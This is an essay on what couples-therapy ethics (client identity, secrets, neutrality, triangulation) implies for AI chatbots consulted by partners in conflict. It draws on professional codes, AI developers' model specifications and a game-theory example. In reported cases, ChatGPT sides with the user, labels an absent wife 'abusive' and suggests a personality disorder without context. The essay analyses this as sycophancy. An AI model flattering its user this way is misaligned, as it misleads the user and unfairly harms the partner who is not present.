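# Lessons from couples therapy ethics for AI serving two people in conflict

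## Couples therapy and the ways partners now use AI

Couples therapy is psychotherapy for two partners and their relationship, usually with one therapist and both partners in the room. Couples therapists have spent decades working out ethical rules for this work, because the two partners often want different things and remember the same events differently. People now take the same quarrels to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it's far from clear how many of the therapists' rules make sense for chatbots.

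Helen and Farid, an invented couple, have been married for nine years. In March Helen lent her brother $4,000 from their joint savings. She remembers telling Farid about it while he was cooking. Farid doesn't remember this, and he found the transfer on a bank statement in June. They have fought about it four times since then, and the fights are now mostly about whether Helen hides things and whether Farid ever listens.

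### Three ways to bring in an AI

Farid could wait until Helen is asleep, open a chatbot and type out his version. This is a private chat, a conversation between the AI and one partner. Helen is the absent partner, who is discussed but isn't there to answer. Daniel Katz, a clinical psychologist who treats individuals and couples, describes such a case in *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (2026), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. A husband whom Katz was seeing together with his wife rushed into a session with a printout of his account of an argument and ChatGPT's commentary on it. The commentary backed him, called his wife's communication "abusive" and suggested traits of narcissistic personality disorder. Katz knew that the husband had a history of trauma and was always on the lookout for threats. ChatGPT had no access to this background and didn't request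 any. Katz gives neither the model nor the husband's exact prompt, and this is only one case, so it shows that such things happen but is weak evidence of how often. An AI system's tendency to agree with or praise its user more than the facts warrant is called sycophancy.

Helen and Farid could also sit down together and use the AI as a mediator, ideally in a joint chat that both can see and write in. Gazit's *AI as a Group Mediator* sketches a version in which the model acts as a facilitator between the partners, and lists better-balanced participation among the hoped-for benefits and dependency among the worries. An NPR reporter tried something similar with David, her boyfriend of less than six months, for Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025). She recorded one of their tense conversations, uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT and asked for its view. ChatGPT replied that she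 was carrying the emotional labour of the relationship. After a further attempt at balance, David asked, "Why do you get 'clear communication'?" She then told ChatGPT to avoid language that casts blame, pasted in a text message from David and asked what was missing on her own end. She found that answer simple and accurate. David had agreed to all of this, but she did the recording, uploading and typing. The AI was therefore answering one partner while the other looked on, which is still the first arrangement even if a couple believes they have a mediator.

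In the third arrangement, a shared account, two people use one login, history and memory, whether or not each knows what the other has written. This may come about without anyone choosing it. Helen and Farid, for example, pay for one subscription because it is cheaper than two. One afternoon Helen asks the assistant how to tell Farid about a second loan. That night Farid opens the app to look for a recipe and sees the title of her conversation in the sidebar. Or the assistant mentions the loan while helping him with the household budget.

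### What a couples therapist does

In individual therapy, the therapist hears about the other people in the client's life only from the client. In a joint session, both partners meet with the same therapist, and each hears what the other says. The therapist gets both accounts, slows the argument down and tries to interest each partner in their own part in it. Katz regards this last step as central because couples have to move from blaming and diagnosing each other to taking some responsibility. *9.1 Introduction*, from an open textbook hosted by the University of Minnesota, presents systems theory as the foundation of this approach. The theory treats the members of a couple or family as interdependent, which is what family therapists mean when they call their work "systemic".

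The therapist also needs a working bond with each partner, including some agreement on what the therapy is for. Therapists call this bond the alliance. A couples therapist has to build two alliances, each while the other partner watches.

This raises three questions that therapists have argued about. The first is whether the client is Helen, Farid, or the couple as a whole. The "client unit" is whoever the therapist owes professional duties to. People who design AI systems have a similar concept, the principal, which is a person or organisation whose instructions the system acts on and whose interests it is meant to serve. The second question is how to handle secrets. If Helen rings the therapist between sessions and mentions the second loan, which Farid doesn't know about, she has shared an individual confidence, and the therapist must either keep it from Farid or pass on something Helen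 said alone. The third question is what fairness requires. Most people would want the therapist to be neutral, in the sense of not siding with one person against the other, but there are several competing definitions of neutrality, and it isn't obvious that even-handedness is fair if one partner has lied and the other hasn't.

Associations of therapists write down their answers in professional ethics codes. The current *Code of Ethics* of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) took effect on 1 January 2026. It separates aspirational values from enforceable standards, and the association's Ethics Committee judges complaints by the standards. The code binds only members of any category and applicants. They can't plead ignorance of a rule, they must follow the code where it is stricter than the law, and resigning during an investigation doesn't end it. The code doesn't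 cover therapists outside the association, who answer to other bodies and to the law, or chatbots, which can't apply for membership.

Even members will find gaps in the code, which its preamble says is not exhaustive. *Ethics and the practice of couple and family therapy* (2011), published in InPsych, the magazine of the Australian Psychological Society, argued that general principles often lack the detail that couple and family therapists need.

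### Triangles

When a couple quarrels, a therapist, a sister or a chatbot can each be the third party. The American psychiatrist Murray Bowen made this situation a building block of his theory of families. In his theory, two people can hold only a little tension before one of them draws in somebody else. Three can hold more because the tension can move among three relationships. Spreading the tension steadies the group, but "nothing is resolved", according to The Bowen Center's *Triangles*.

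The theory also describes how the three people's positions change with tension. In calm periods, two people are close "insiders" and the third is an uncomfortable outsider. When moderate tension develops between the insiders, the more uncomfortable one moves towards the outsider, leaving the other as the new outsider. At high tension, the outside position becomes the preferred one, and an insider may try to gain it by getting the other two to fight. The Bowen Center illustrates this with a couple, Michael and Martha, and their daughter Amy. Martha feels criticised by Michael and focuses on Amy, which leaves him outside. Later, when Martha and Amy clash, Michael agrees with Martha that Amy is the problem, and the conflict shifts to him and Amy. If that conflict becomes too heated, Martha sides with Amy, and the conflict returns to the couple. This is a teaching example and isn't evidence about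 families in general, but the moves are easy to recognise.

Farid's late-night chat is the moderate-tension move. He is uncomfortable with Helen, so he turns to a third party, which leaves her outside. A wife in that position told The Irish Times in *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), "Suddenly there’s no longer just two of us in this relationship", and said she felt judged by the AI. It gets worse when the partner brings the chatbot's opinion back into the argument. Psychotherapists warned The Independent that quoting a chatbot as evidence creates a two-against-one dynamic, as bdnews24 reported in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026).

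Bowen's triangles are an imperfect fit for a chatbot. They keep shifting because everyone in them has something at stake, and whoever is on the outside pushes to get back in. A chatbot has no place in the family to protect. A sister would eventually get tired of hearing about the $4,000, start to feel sorry for Helen, or say that Farid should talk to his wife. An AI system does that only if its developer has trained it to, so Farid can keep turning to it comfortably for as long as he likes.

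Family therapists disagree about whether a triangle is always bad. Philip Guerin treats dysfunction as part of the concept, and told Ruth Wetherford in an interview that the arrangement "inhibits people in the system" from dealing with their difficulties. Faith Drew, the family therapist whom the NPR reporter consulted, called the reporter's use of ChatGPT a classic case of triangulation but still saw value in it, provided that the user asks things like "What is my role in the conflict?" She worried that talking to an AI "never forces me back" to the other person. Drew's view seems more useful here, partly because couples therapists are third parties themselves, and Guerin's definition makes it hard to say what they are doing right. A third party should be judged by whether it sends people back to each other.

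### How many people do this

About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee leaked to The New York Times. Kashmir Hill drew on the document in "A.I. Is His Wingman", published on 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, stresses that these are internal findings, not statistics OpenAI has published. He also reports that OpenAI's own researchers warn that the relationship advice can inflame emotions.

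Nearly half of 15% is about 7% of all conversations. That 7% includes conversations about bosses, flatmates, mothers and dates. For example, the man Hill follows, a hedge-fund worker in his late twenties, has chatbots decode messages from his dates. The share about a husband, wife or long-term partner must be smaller, but the reported figures don't separate it out.

The leaked document's figure isn't directly comparable with an older one from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which presented a large usage study in September 2025. Axelson (2025), writing for the Boston radio station WBUR, reported from that study that 1.9% of users sought relationship advice or discussed personal feelings, but the figure is a share of messages, not users. The leaked document counts conversations and sorts them under different headings, so the two figures don't establish a near-fourfold rise in a year.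 The choice of headings makes a large difference in this sort of data. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from October 2026 in which "practical advice" makes up 28.1% of requests, and in 2025 that kind of request included meal plans and workouts.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds that 27% of US adults who go online use AI for emotional or social purposes. According to Kim Da-un (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24, YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults for the survey in May 2026 and then drew a sample of 1,000 regular AI users. Half of those who used chatbots this way felt better for it when stressed or angry. Kim also reports a Korean poll of 1,110 young jobseekers that is more relevant to couples. Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named friends,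 26% generative AI, 18% family and 13% a romantic partner. Many of them are presumably single, which would lower the last figure. The most useful figure would be the number of people who live with a partner and ask a chatbot about that partner, but none of these surveys measures it.

### The "third actor" in therapists' cases

In the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey, as summarised by Sentio, a therapist-training organisation, 77% of psychologists said that their patients use AI. The fullest account from a couples therapist is *The Third Actor in the Room*, by Katherine Hertlein, a professor of couple and family therapy at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. It begins with a man she calls Robert. Hertlein had been seeing him and his wife for two years and had come to think that he had bipolar disorder. He booked an individual session to talk about the couple's latest fight,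 and before she could raise the diagnosis, he told her that he had asked ChatGPT and it had ruled the disorder out. Another client recorded an entire fight with his wife, said that AI had found his wife in the wrong, and sent Hertlein the recording after she had insisted that he shouldn't.

Hertlein explains this as a loop in which the client asks why they feel as they do, the AI offers an explanation, and the client feels understood and adds more detail, which the AI works into a more polished explanation. By the time the client sees the therapist, the AI has partly shaped their memory of the fight. This is why she and her colleague Paul Springer call AI a "third actor" in the therapy. They mean that a therapist should ask how it affects the people around it, as well as whether its advice was correct. The term doesn't imply that AI is a person. Hertlein thinks AI can help when someone uses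 it to gather their thoughts before a hard conversation, but that it does harm when someone spends hours perfecting the case against their partner without ever discussing it with them. Before each session, she now asks both Robert and his wife what AI tools they have been using.

With Springer and a third colleague, Rajaei, Hertlein has also proposed nine ethical principles for AI in couple and family therapy (2026):

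- autonomy, both individual and collective
- safety
- confidentiality with multiple stakeholders
- transparency and informed consent
- professional responsibility
- systemic beneficence, or doing good to the whole system of people involved
- fidelity to the therapeutic relationship
- effectiveness
- systemic justice and fairness

Most of these would fit in any medical code. The unusual ones are collective autonomy, which applies when a couple has a decision to make together, and confidentiality with multiple stakeholders, which applies when a fact about a marriage belongs to both partners.

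The principles are guidance for therapists, not findings about how chatbots affect couples. The companion work, Hertlein and Springer's *Artificial Intelligence in Couple and Family Therapy* (2026), also offers guidance. It sets out competencies for therapists in six domains, drawing on three earlier frameworks from family therapy, remote mental health care and medicine. The "third actor" article is based on cases from Hertlein's practice. Those cases probably overrepresent problems, since couples in therapy are already unhappy and would have little to report about a chatbot that quietly helped.

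Other evidence is more favourable to chatbots. Therapists interviewed for *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* mostly thought that their clients' own use of chatbots was helpful. One described a client who consulted ChatGPT after an argument with his roommate and, rather than being flattered, was advised to apologise. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* describes the field as "still in its infancy" but singles out a randomised trial by Vowels and colleagues. Adults with a relationship problem either had one session with a chatbot or did an evidence-based writing exercise in which they reappraised a conflict. The two groups improved about equally on several measures, including relationship satisfaction. This is mildly encouraging, though results from a single session may not hold for months of private chats about the same marriage.

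### Where a chatbot's position differs

Much of the therapists' unease comes from facts about their own position that don't hold for a chatbot. Therapists can lose their licences, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have one. They also differ in what they remember about a client. Hertlein could weigh ChatGPT's opinion against two years of Robert's history, whereas a chatbot may start from nothing each time or carry details over from earlier conversations, depending on the product and its settings. Whatever it keeps is attached to an account, which may not correspond to one person.

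Katz had also met Helen, the wife in the printout, and ChatGPT hadn't. But a therapist who saw only Farid wouldn't have met her either, so this problem isn't specific to machines. Katz's underlying claim is that therapists know to be cautious about people who aren't present, and a developer could at least try to train that habit into a model. Watching a couple over time seems harder to replace, because a typed account of a quarrel leaves out the partners' physical reactions. Over many sessions, Katz has seen Farid's jaw clench and his shoulders tighten at the first sign of criticism, and this limits which interpretations Katz is willing to make.

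The last difference is the number of users. A therapist with a bad habit harms only their own clients. About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center figures in Psychiatric Times (2026), so a bad habit in a popular model affects many marriages at once. It can also affect both partners in one marriage. Farid and Helen might consult the same model on the same night, in separate private chats, and each come away with its support, whereas a human therapist seeing both of them would notice this happening.

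## Who the client is

Farid has more or less decided to leave Helen, who wants to save the marriage. They go to a couples therapist, who has to work out what she is trying to achieve, since Helen will see anything that makes it easier for Farid to leave as a failure.

The therapist could treat Helen and Farid as two clients, the couple as a single client, or one of them as the client and the other as a guest. The choice makes little practical difference as long as both partners mainly want to fight less, but it matters a lot once one of them wants to leave.

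### Two clients, one client, or a client and a guest

Therapists who see two clients together owe both of them the same duties. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel (2016) take this view of any couple who arrive together for treatment in *Caught in the Middle*, a training course on the ethics of couples and family work. In one of their cases, adapted from real events, Ralph and Hope-Anna Prayer both told their therapist at the first session that they wanted to make the marriage work. It gradually became clear that Ralph felt an intense need to leave but didn't want to hurt Hope-Anna by telling her, and that she wasn't picking up his signals. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel don't blame the therapist for being unable to satisfy both. She can help each of them state their wishes more clearly, and ideally she would have warned them at the start that their goals might conflict. But neither partner gets the wholehearted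 support that an individual therapist could give.

Other therapists treat the couple as the client. In *9.2 Ethical Considerations*, a chapter of an open counselling textbook, Hegblom, Ahmed, Fischer and colleagues (2025) teach that the client is generally the couple or family system, and that the counsellor attends mainly to the group's dynamics and less to any one member's needs. They want everyone to understand this from the start, partly so that nobody expects an advocate. Counselling Directory's *Who is the client in couple therapy?* more gently suggests that it can be "helpful to think of" the relationship as a third element beside the two partners. Talking about the relationship as something real keeps the conversation away from who is to blame. With Helen and Farid, the therapist could ask what happens between them whenever money comes up, and leave aside whether Helen really mentioned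 the loan while he was cooking.

If Farid wants to leave, though, it's unclear what serving the couple involves, and two therapists who sincerely call the couple their client could disagree about it. One who thinks it means preserving the relationship will lean towards Helen. Another might care mostly about how the two people treat each other, and count a decent separation as a good result.

The guest arrangement usually grows out of individual therapy. In another of Koocher and Keith-Spiegel's cases, Viola Fuss had been seeing a therapist alone for several months and asked to bring in her fiancé, Knotts Snice. She expected the therapist to take her side and get him to behave differently, but he came hoping for help with his own anger and drinking. The therapist hadn't told either of them what Knotts's role would be. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel want therapists to tell a guest before any work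 begins that he isn't a client, and they suggest that the notes could list him as a "client for limited purposes". If Viola then decided to leave Knotts, her therapist could help her leave, and Knotts would need a therapist of his own. This arrangement is the easiest to run and the closest to Farid's private chat, although Helen isn't even a guest there.

### Margolin's rule and the wish to leave

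Gayla Margolin set out these conflicts in *American Psychologist* in 1982, and later writers on the ethics of family therapy often reuse her examples. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel retell two of them. In one, a mother brings her son to therapy so that he will behave better, which may relieve her but do little for him. In the other, a wife wants to get over her fear of ending her marriage, while her husband wants things to stay as they are. The rule for such cases is that the therapist should try to ensure that one family member's improvement doesn't harm another. The Australian Psychological Society's 2011 article asks "whose voice will prevail?" and then repeats this rule almost word for word.

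This is a good aim, but as a strict rule it fails in the case of the frightened wife. If she loses her fear and leaves, her husband is worse off by his own account. If the therapist avoids the subject to protect him, she stays afraid for his sake. Taken literally, the rule lets whichever partner prefers things as they are veto a change. Economists would call it a demand for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

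Koocher and Keith-Spiegel soften the rule. If therapy may lead one or both partners to seek a divorce, the therapist should tell the couple about that possibility early on, as part of getting their consent. Her duty is then to disclose a risk, which she can do, rather than to prevent a loss that may be unavoidable.

Koocher and Keith-Spiegel also think, with good reason, that a therapist's own values become critically important here. In 1975 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) reported that the family therapists it had surveyed tended to assume that staying married was the better adjustment for a woman, defer to the husband's needs over the wife's, and judge affairs by a double standard. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel believe that social change and better training have improved matters a good deal since then. *A Feminist approach to family therapy with resources packet*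 (2017) makes a similar complaint that much of family therapy reinforces stereotyped sex roles without questioning them. Such bias is a particular worry when therapists treat the couple as the client, because doing what is "good for the marriage" sounds impartial but, for the therapists the task force described, would often have meant favoring the husband.

A therapist's values can bias the work toward saving a marriage or toward ending it. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel describe a devout therapist, Ramona Church, who tells clients to "grow up" even when both partners are seriously considering divorce, and warns that she will have nothing more to do with them if they divorce. She would presumably say that she was serving the marriage, though neither partner had asked her to save it at any cost. Carl Clueless makes the opposite mistake. He sits through one angry session with a couple whose families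 had arranged their marriage in India, then asks whether they have considered divorce, and the couple never comes back.

*Family or individual therapy*, a paper on the ethics of choosing between the two, argues that the problem runs deeper than any therapist's bias because the individual and the social unit are interdependent yet in irreducible conflict. If that is right, the choice between treating the individual and treating the couple begins before the first session. A therapist who offers couples therapy to a man who wants to leave his partner has already treated his question as a joint one. She could have offered him individual therapy, or discernment counselling, a short format for couples who disagree about whether to stay together.

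### What the ethics codes require

Under Standard I of the AAMFT code, on responsibility to clients, members should advance the welfare of both families and individuals, and look for a fair balance when goals within a family conflict. Standard 1.7 leaves decisions about the relationship, including divorce, to the clients, and the therapist helps them understand the consequences. When a third party, such as a court, has asked for the service, Standard 1.12 requires the therapist to make clear at the outset what her relationship with each party is.

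The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT), a separate body, approved its current code in December 2025. Under standard 3.9, a therapist treating a family must consider possible conflicts between the family unit and each member. The therapist must also clarify "which person or persons are clients/patients" and what relationship they will have with each participant, at the start and throughout treatment. Under standard 3.10, therapists who combine individual and couples work, at once or in sequence, must take reasonable care to avoid or minimise the resulting conflicts. This standard would have applied to Viola's therapist as soon as Knotts joined a session. CAMFT members must also record any change in the unit they are treating. Where clinically appropriate, they tell clients that separation and divorce are the clients' own responsibility.

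Standard 10.02 of the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) requires psychologists to take reasonable steps at the outset to clarify which people in a couple or family are clients, and what relationship they will have with each person. If a psychologist may later face conflicting roles, for instance because a husband's lawyer wants the couple's therapist as a witness in the divorce, she must clarify and change her role or withdraw from it.

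So a therapist has to decide who the client is and balance the interests involved, but she could name both partners as clients, or only one, and comply with all three codes. None of them ranks the relationship above the people in it. CAMFT comes closest, because standard 3.9 treats the family unit as something that can conflict with its members, but even there the clients are a "person or persons". The field's textbooks teach that the system is the client, but a therapist could reject that view without breaking these rules. The standards on divorce even suggest the opposite, since it would be odd to leave partners free to end a relationship that outranked them.

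A duty to clarify can prevent harm, though it may look thin because a therapist could meet it with a paragraph on a consent form. Much of the harm in Koocher and Keith-Spiegel's cases comes from surprise. Viola thought she had hired an ally and Knotts thought he had found a therapist, and ten minutes of plain talk beforehand would have prevented both misunderstandings.

### Whether a relationship can be a client

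One objection to treating the relationship as the client is that a relationship can't consent to treatment, complain to an ethics committee, feel worse after a session or dismiss the therapist, while Helen and Farid can each do all of these. If something harms the relationship without harming either of them or somebody else, such as a child, it's hard to see why anyone should care. Hegblom and colleagues seem to accept part of this objection in practice, because they require consent from each partner even though they regard the couple as the client.

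Defenders can point out that professionals often serve abstract clients. A lawyer can represent a company, which can't feel anything either. But a company has directors and rules about who speaks for it when they disagree, while a couple has only two members, and neither has a casting vote. The therapist can treat Helen and Farid's joint word as the couple's when they agree, but if they disagree about whether to stay together, only she is left to speak for the couple, and she would be taking instructions from herself.

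"The relationship is the client" is better defended as a description of where a therapist directs her attention. Some problems are hard to see in either partner alone. Helen may hide things because Farid explodes, and Farid may explode because Helen hides things. A therapist who works only on his temper or only on her honesty will miss how each provokes the other. Partners also lose things together that neither would list as a personal complaint, such as being able to mention money at breakfast. These are strong reasons to work on what happens between the partners, but they don't show that the therapist owes the relationship anything beyond what she owes Helen and Farid.

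When somebody refuses therapy, the therapist's duties are to the individuals, even if the therapist's attention is on their relationship. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel describe a family therapist who wouldn't treat a family of five unless everyone attended every session, although the eldest child had no interest in coming. They allow that he may have had good theoretical reasons, but they reject both coercing the reluctant member and letting one refusal deprive the others of help. In their view, the therapist should at least name colleagues who would see the willing members. By the same reasoning, Farid's therapist can spend every session on the pattern between him and Helen without the marriage becoming a third client that Farid would wrong by leaving.

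### How AI developers rank the people involved

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, although the order isn't a strict hierarchy and users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Everybody else is a non-principal. Claude should still care about their wellbeing and be honest and considerate towards them, but it doesn't represent them. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude treats the other side decently but doesn't argue for them. In Farid's private chat, he is the user and Helen is a non-principal, roughly like a client's spouse in individual therapy.

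The constitution also allows for several users at once. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them, or give them authority over different matters, and Claude should generally follow these instructions. Anthropic has in mind something like a large organisation, where one person is in charge of design and another of resources. Few couples have agreed on such a division of authority, and Helen and Farid are fighting over who gets to decide about the savings. If the operator has given no guidance, Claude has to use its judgement.

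OpenAI has a similar ranking, called the chain of command, in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the version revised on 29 October 2026, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already used the chain of command to reconcile conflicting instructions, and Mowshowitz (2026) found it fundamentally unchanged in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a line-by-line comparison of the new text with the old. Two of the Spec's five values cover people outside the conversation. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

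The chain of command ranks roles, and in a joint chat Helen and Farid are both users. If Helen asks for a plan to rebuild trust and Farid then asks for a fair way to split the savings, the ranking doesn't put either request first. The developer of a couples app could settle this by instructing the model to treat both partners equally or to follow whoever opened the account, and it may have commercial reasons for its choice. CAMFT's standard 3.9 requires a therapist to tell both partners their status. To match that, the developer would have to show Helen and Farid which choice it had made.

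The new Spec is more helpful on the related temptation to decide for people what they really want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be replacing the person's judgement with its own. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect. OpenAI's example is somebody who would later regret sending an angry email. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision already made. This is close to the therapists' standards on divorce. If Farid is about to tell Helen by text at midnight that it's over, GPT could suggest that he sleep on it, but it shouldn't write him a warm message to Helen instead, on the assumption that he really wants to stay.

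According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. A model that took "the relationship" as its client would, roughly speaking, work out what was best for the marriage as a whole and quietly steer both partners towards it. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's approach.

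These documents describe intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to get good judgement in situations the instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz doubts that models learn much judgement from the new examples, because many have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Two users who want opposite things from the same marriage are a difficult case, and a model could follow every line of the ranking without being able to work out how to respond.

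### One assistant, two principals

Computer scientists have a mathematical version of the problem. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together, and the machine's goal is to maximise the person's payoff. Only the person knows what that payoff is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a machine that serves several people with different payoffs. In the case it analyses most closely, the people first show their preferences by choosing among some options. The machine then estimates each person's payoff from every option and picks the option with the highest total payoff.

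Suppose Helen gets a job offer in another city. She and Farid can move, stay, or delay the decision for a year. The assistant knows both partners' utilities, where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. If they can't agree, their fallback is to go on fighting, which is worth 2 to each of them.

| Option | Helen (A) | Farid (B) | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 10 | 2 | 12 | (10 − 2) × (2 − 2) = 0 |
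| Stay | 3 | 7 | 10 | (3 − 2) × (7 − 2) = 5 |
| Delay | 6 | 5 | 11 | (6 − 2) × (5 − 2) = 12 |

An assistant that serves only Helen picks moving, and one that serves only Farid picks staying. An assistant that maximises the partners' combined benefit also picks moving, because Helen's large gain outweighs Farid's loss. One that maximises the Nash product, which is the two partners' gains over a permanent quarrel multiplied together, picks delay. Moving scores zero on this measure because it leaves Farid no better off than the quarrel would, and no gain for Helen can make up for that.

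The assistant has the same facts in every case, so the choice of rule determines who the client is. Maximising Helen's utility makes her the only client. Maximising the sum treats the couple as one client, and Farid's 2 counts only as part of their total. Maximising the Nash product treats them as two clients, each of whom must get something out of the deal. A developer who says the assistant simply does "what's best for both of you" has chosen one of these rules, or some other, perhaps without noticing.

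In this example, what Margolin's rule allows depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the couple's present life, in which they stay put, then moving and delaying both leave Farid worse off, and the rule allows only staying. If the baseline is the fallback of 2 each, none of the three options leaves either of them worse off, so the rule allows all three. Helen and Farid would probably disagree about which baseline to use as well.

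The sum also requires both partners' numbers to be on the same scale. If Farid's true utilities were twice as large, the totals would be 14 for moving, 17 for staying and 16 for delaying, and the couple would stay. Nobody knows how to check whether Farid's 7 is as good for him as a 7 would be for Helen. The Nash product avoids this problem because doubling all of Farid's numbers, including his fallback, doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged.

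### Why partners gain by exaggerating

In practice the assistant has to rely on what the partners tell it, and they have reasons to misreport their preferences. Suppose the assistant maximises the sum and Farid reports 10 for staying when his true utility is 7. Staying now totals 13 and beats moving at 12. Farid's real utility rises from 2 to 7, and Helen's falls from 10 to 3. If Helen suspects this, she can report 0 for staying, which lowers its total to 10, so moving wins again. Farid can respond by reporting 0 for moving. Delay then wins with 11, which happens to be a reasonable compromise, but the assistant has reached it using false reports from both partners.

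Farid's first lie doesn't change the result under the Nash product. If he reports 10 for staying, the product for staying is 1 × 8 = 8, still below the 12 for delay. But he can change the result by understating the value of the compromise. If he reports that delay is worth only 3 to him, its product falls to 4 × 1 = 4, and staying wins with 5. He can also claim that he would be fine without an agreement. If he reports a fallback of 5, delay gives him no gain and scores zero, moving falls below his fallback, and staying wins with 1 × 2 = 2.

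Farid's fallback may really be 5, because he has family nearby and a flat in his own name. Maximising the Nash product then selects the outcome he wants without any lie on his part, because he can walk away and Helen can't. Couples therapists would recognise the situation, and many would hesitate to call the result fair.

A cleverer rule won't fully solve the problem. Fickinger and colleagues connect their game to impossibility theorems about voting, including the central one on strategic misreporting, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. It applies when there are at least three options, any of them can win, and people may rank them in any order. Under those conditions, the only rule without chance under which nobody ever gains by lying is one that always gives the same person their favourite. An assistant can therefore remove every reason to lie about preferences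 by having only one client. Tossing a coin to decide whose favourite wins also removes the incentive, but in this example it would never choose delay, which is neither partner's favourite.

Fickinger and colleagues study how far people are discouraged from misleading a machine when they have to live with the consequences. In their game, people reveal their preferences by making real choices and receiving the payoffs, so someone who pretends to like a bad option has to put up with it for a while. The idea is promising for an assistant that watches a couple's choices over a long period, but it does little for a chatbot, because Farid can type "I'd be devastated if we moved" without giving anything up. In a joint session, Helen might at least reply that he spent most of last year complaining about the town.

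The example also treats the utilities as fixed, whereas couples therapy is partly an attempt to change them. Farid's utility for moving may be 2 because he fears that Helen will have a career there and he will have nobody. A good conversation could raise that number without either of them trading anything. A therapist or chatbot that went straight to adding up the utilities would miss that chance.

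The model fits divorce even less well. A couple can move to another city together only if both partners agree, so an assistant could sensibly look for the option that is best for the two of them. Staying married also requires both to agree, but either partner can decide to leave. If Farid has made up his mind, staying together is no longer an option, however much weight the assistant gives Helen's wishes. An assistant that keeps working out compromises for her is offering something that only Farid can give. It could still help her say what she wants him to hear before he goes, and help both of them with the decisions they have to make jointly, such as what to do about the lease and their remaining savings.

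## When only one partner is talking

Suppose Helen refuses to go to couples therapy. Farid finds a therapist for himself and spends most of each hour talking about her. In *Individual Therapy for Couple Problems* (2014), Gurman and Burton observe that many people who want help with a relationship end up in individual therapy, despite good evidence that joint therapy works. Sometimes the partner won't come, and sometimes the client or the therapist prefers to work one to one. Gurman and Burton think that their profession has largely neglected the subject, and they name five areas of concern. In Farid's case these might look as follows:

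- The arrangement limits what can change. Farid can practise staying calm about money, but Helen isn't there to practise anything.
- The therapist may take sides. She has an alliance with Farid and none with Helen, and agreeing with him about Helen is an easy way to strengthen it.
- Her assessment may be wrong, because everything she knows about Helen comes from somebody who is angry with Helen.
- The therapy may lack a clear focus. Farid and his therapist could be working on his temper, on the marriage, or on what is supposedly wrong with Helen.
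- The therapist has ethical obligations to think about towards both partners, including the one who never attends.

All of this applies to Farid's late-night chats too, except that a therapist could at least ring Helen and invite her in.

The Family Institute, a therapy centre at Northwestern University, warns that a client whose therapist reinforces his complaints may feel understood at first but later despair, because he can't change his partner through his own therapy. The Couples Institute's *How you can avoid harm and help relationships* describes how the client grows more certain of his story as his picture of his partner becomes more one-dimensional. These are clinicians' impressions, but clients have reported something similar.

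### What clients remember their therapists saying

A survey published in 2022 asked people who had seen an individual therapist about relationship problems whether the therapist had suggested that their partner would never change, had a diagnosable disorder or had bad motives. It also asked whether the therapist had called the relationship doomed or recommended a break-up. Many clients remembered such statements, and those who remembered more of them reported worse outcomes for the relationship and an earlier end to therapy.

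In a follow-up published in 2024, researchers asked similar questions of 270 people who had been in couples therapy, where the other partner's presence might restrain the therapist. They recruited these clients in 2018 and 2019 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of the clients, 28% said the therapist had proposed individual therapy instead of couples therapy, and 14% said the therapist had told one partner that the other had a personality problem that was damaging the marriage. Four other statements were each reported by 10% or 11%: that the couple were incompatible, that the therapist couldn't help them, that the marriage was probably beyond repair, and that divorce was the best or most realistic option. Altogether, 40% remembered at least one of the six.

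Clients who remembered more kinds of statement found the therapy less helpful (a correlation of −0.25) and the relationship worse afterwards (−0.23). These associations are weak, each accounting for roughly 5% or 6% of the variation. Each further kind of statement was also associated with about 46% higher odds of separation. The published figure of 38% seems to come from reading the regression coefficient, 0.377, as a percentage, when it is in log-odds.

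I don't think much weight can rest on the size of these numbers.

Clients recalled conversations from any time in the past, without transcripts, and someone whose marriage ended may remember the therapist as more pessimistic than they were. Some therapists may also have been pessimistic because the relationship was already failing. Proposing individual therapy is sometimes sensible, so the 40% overstates how many therapists did something wrong.

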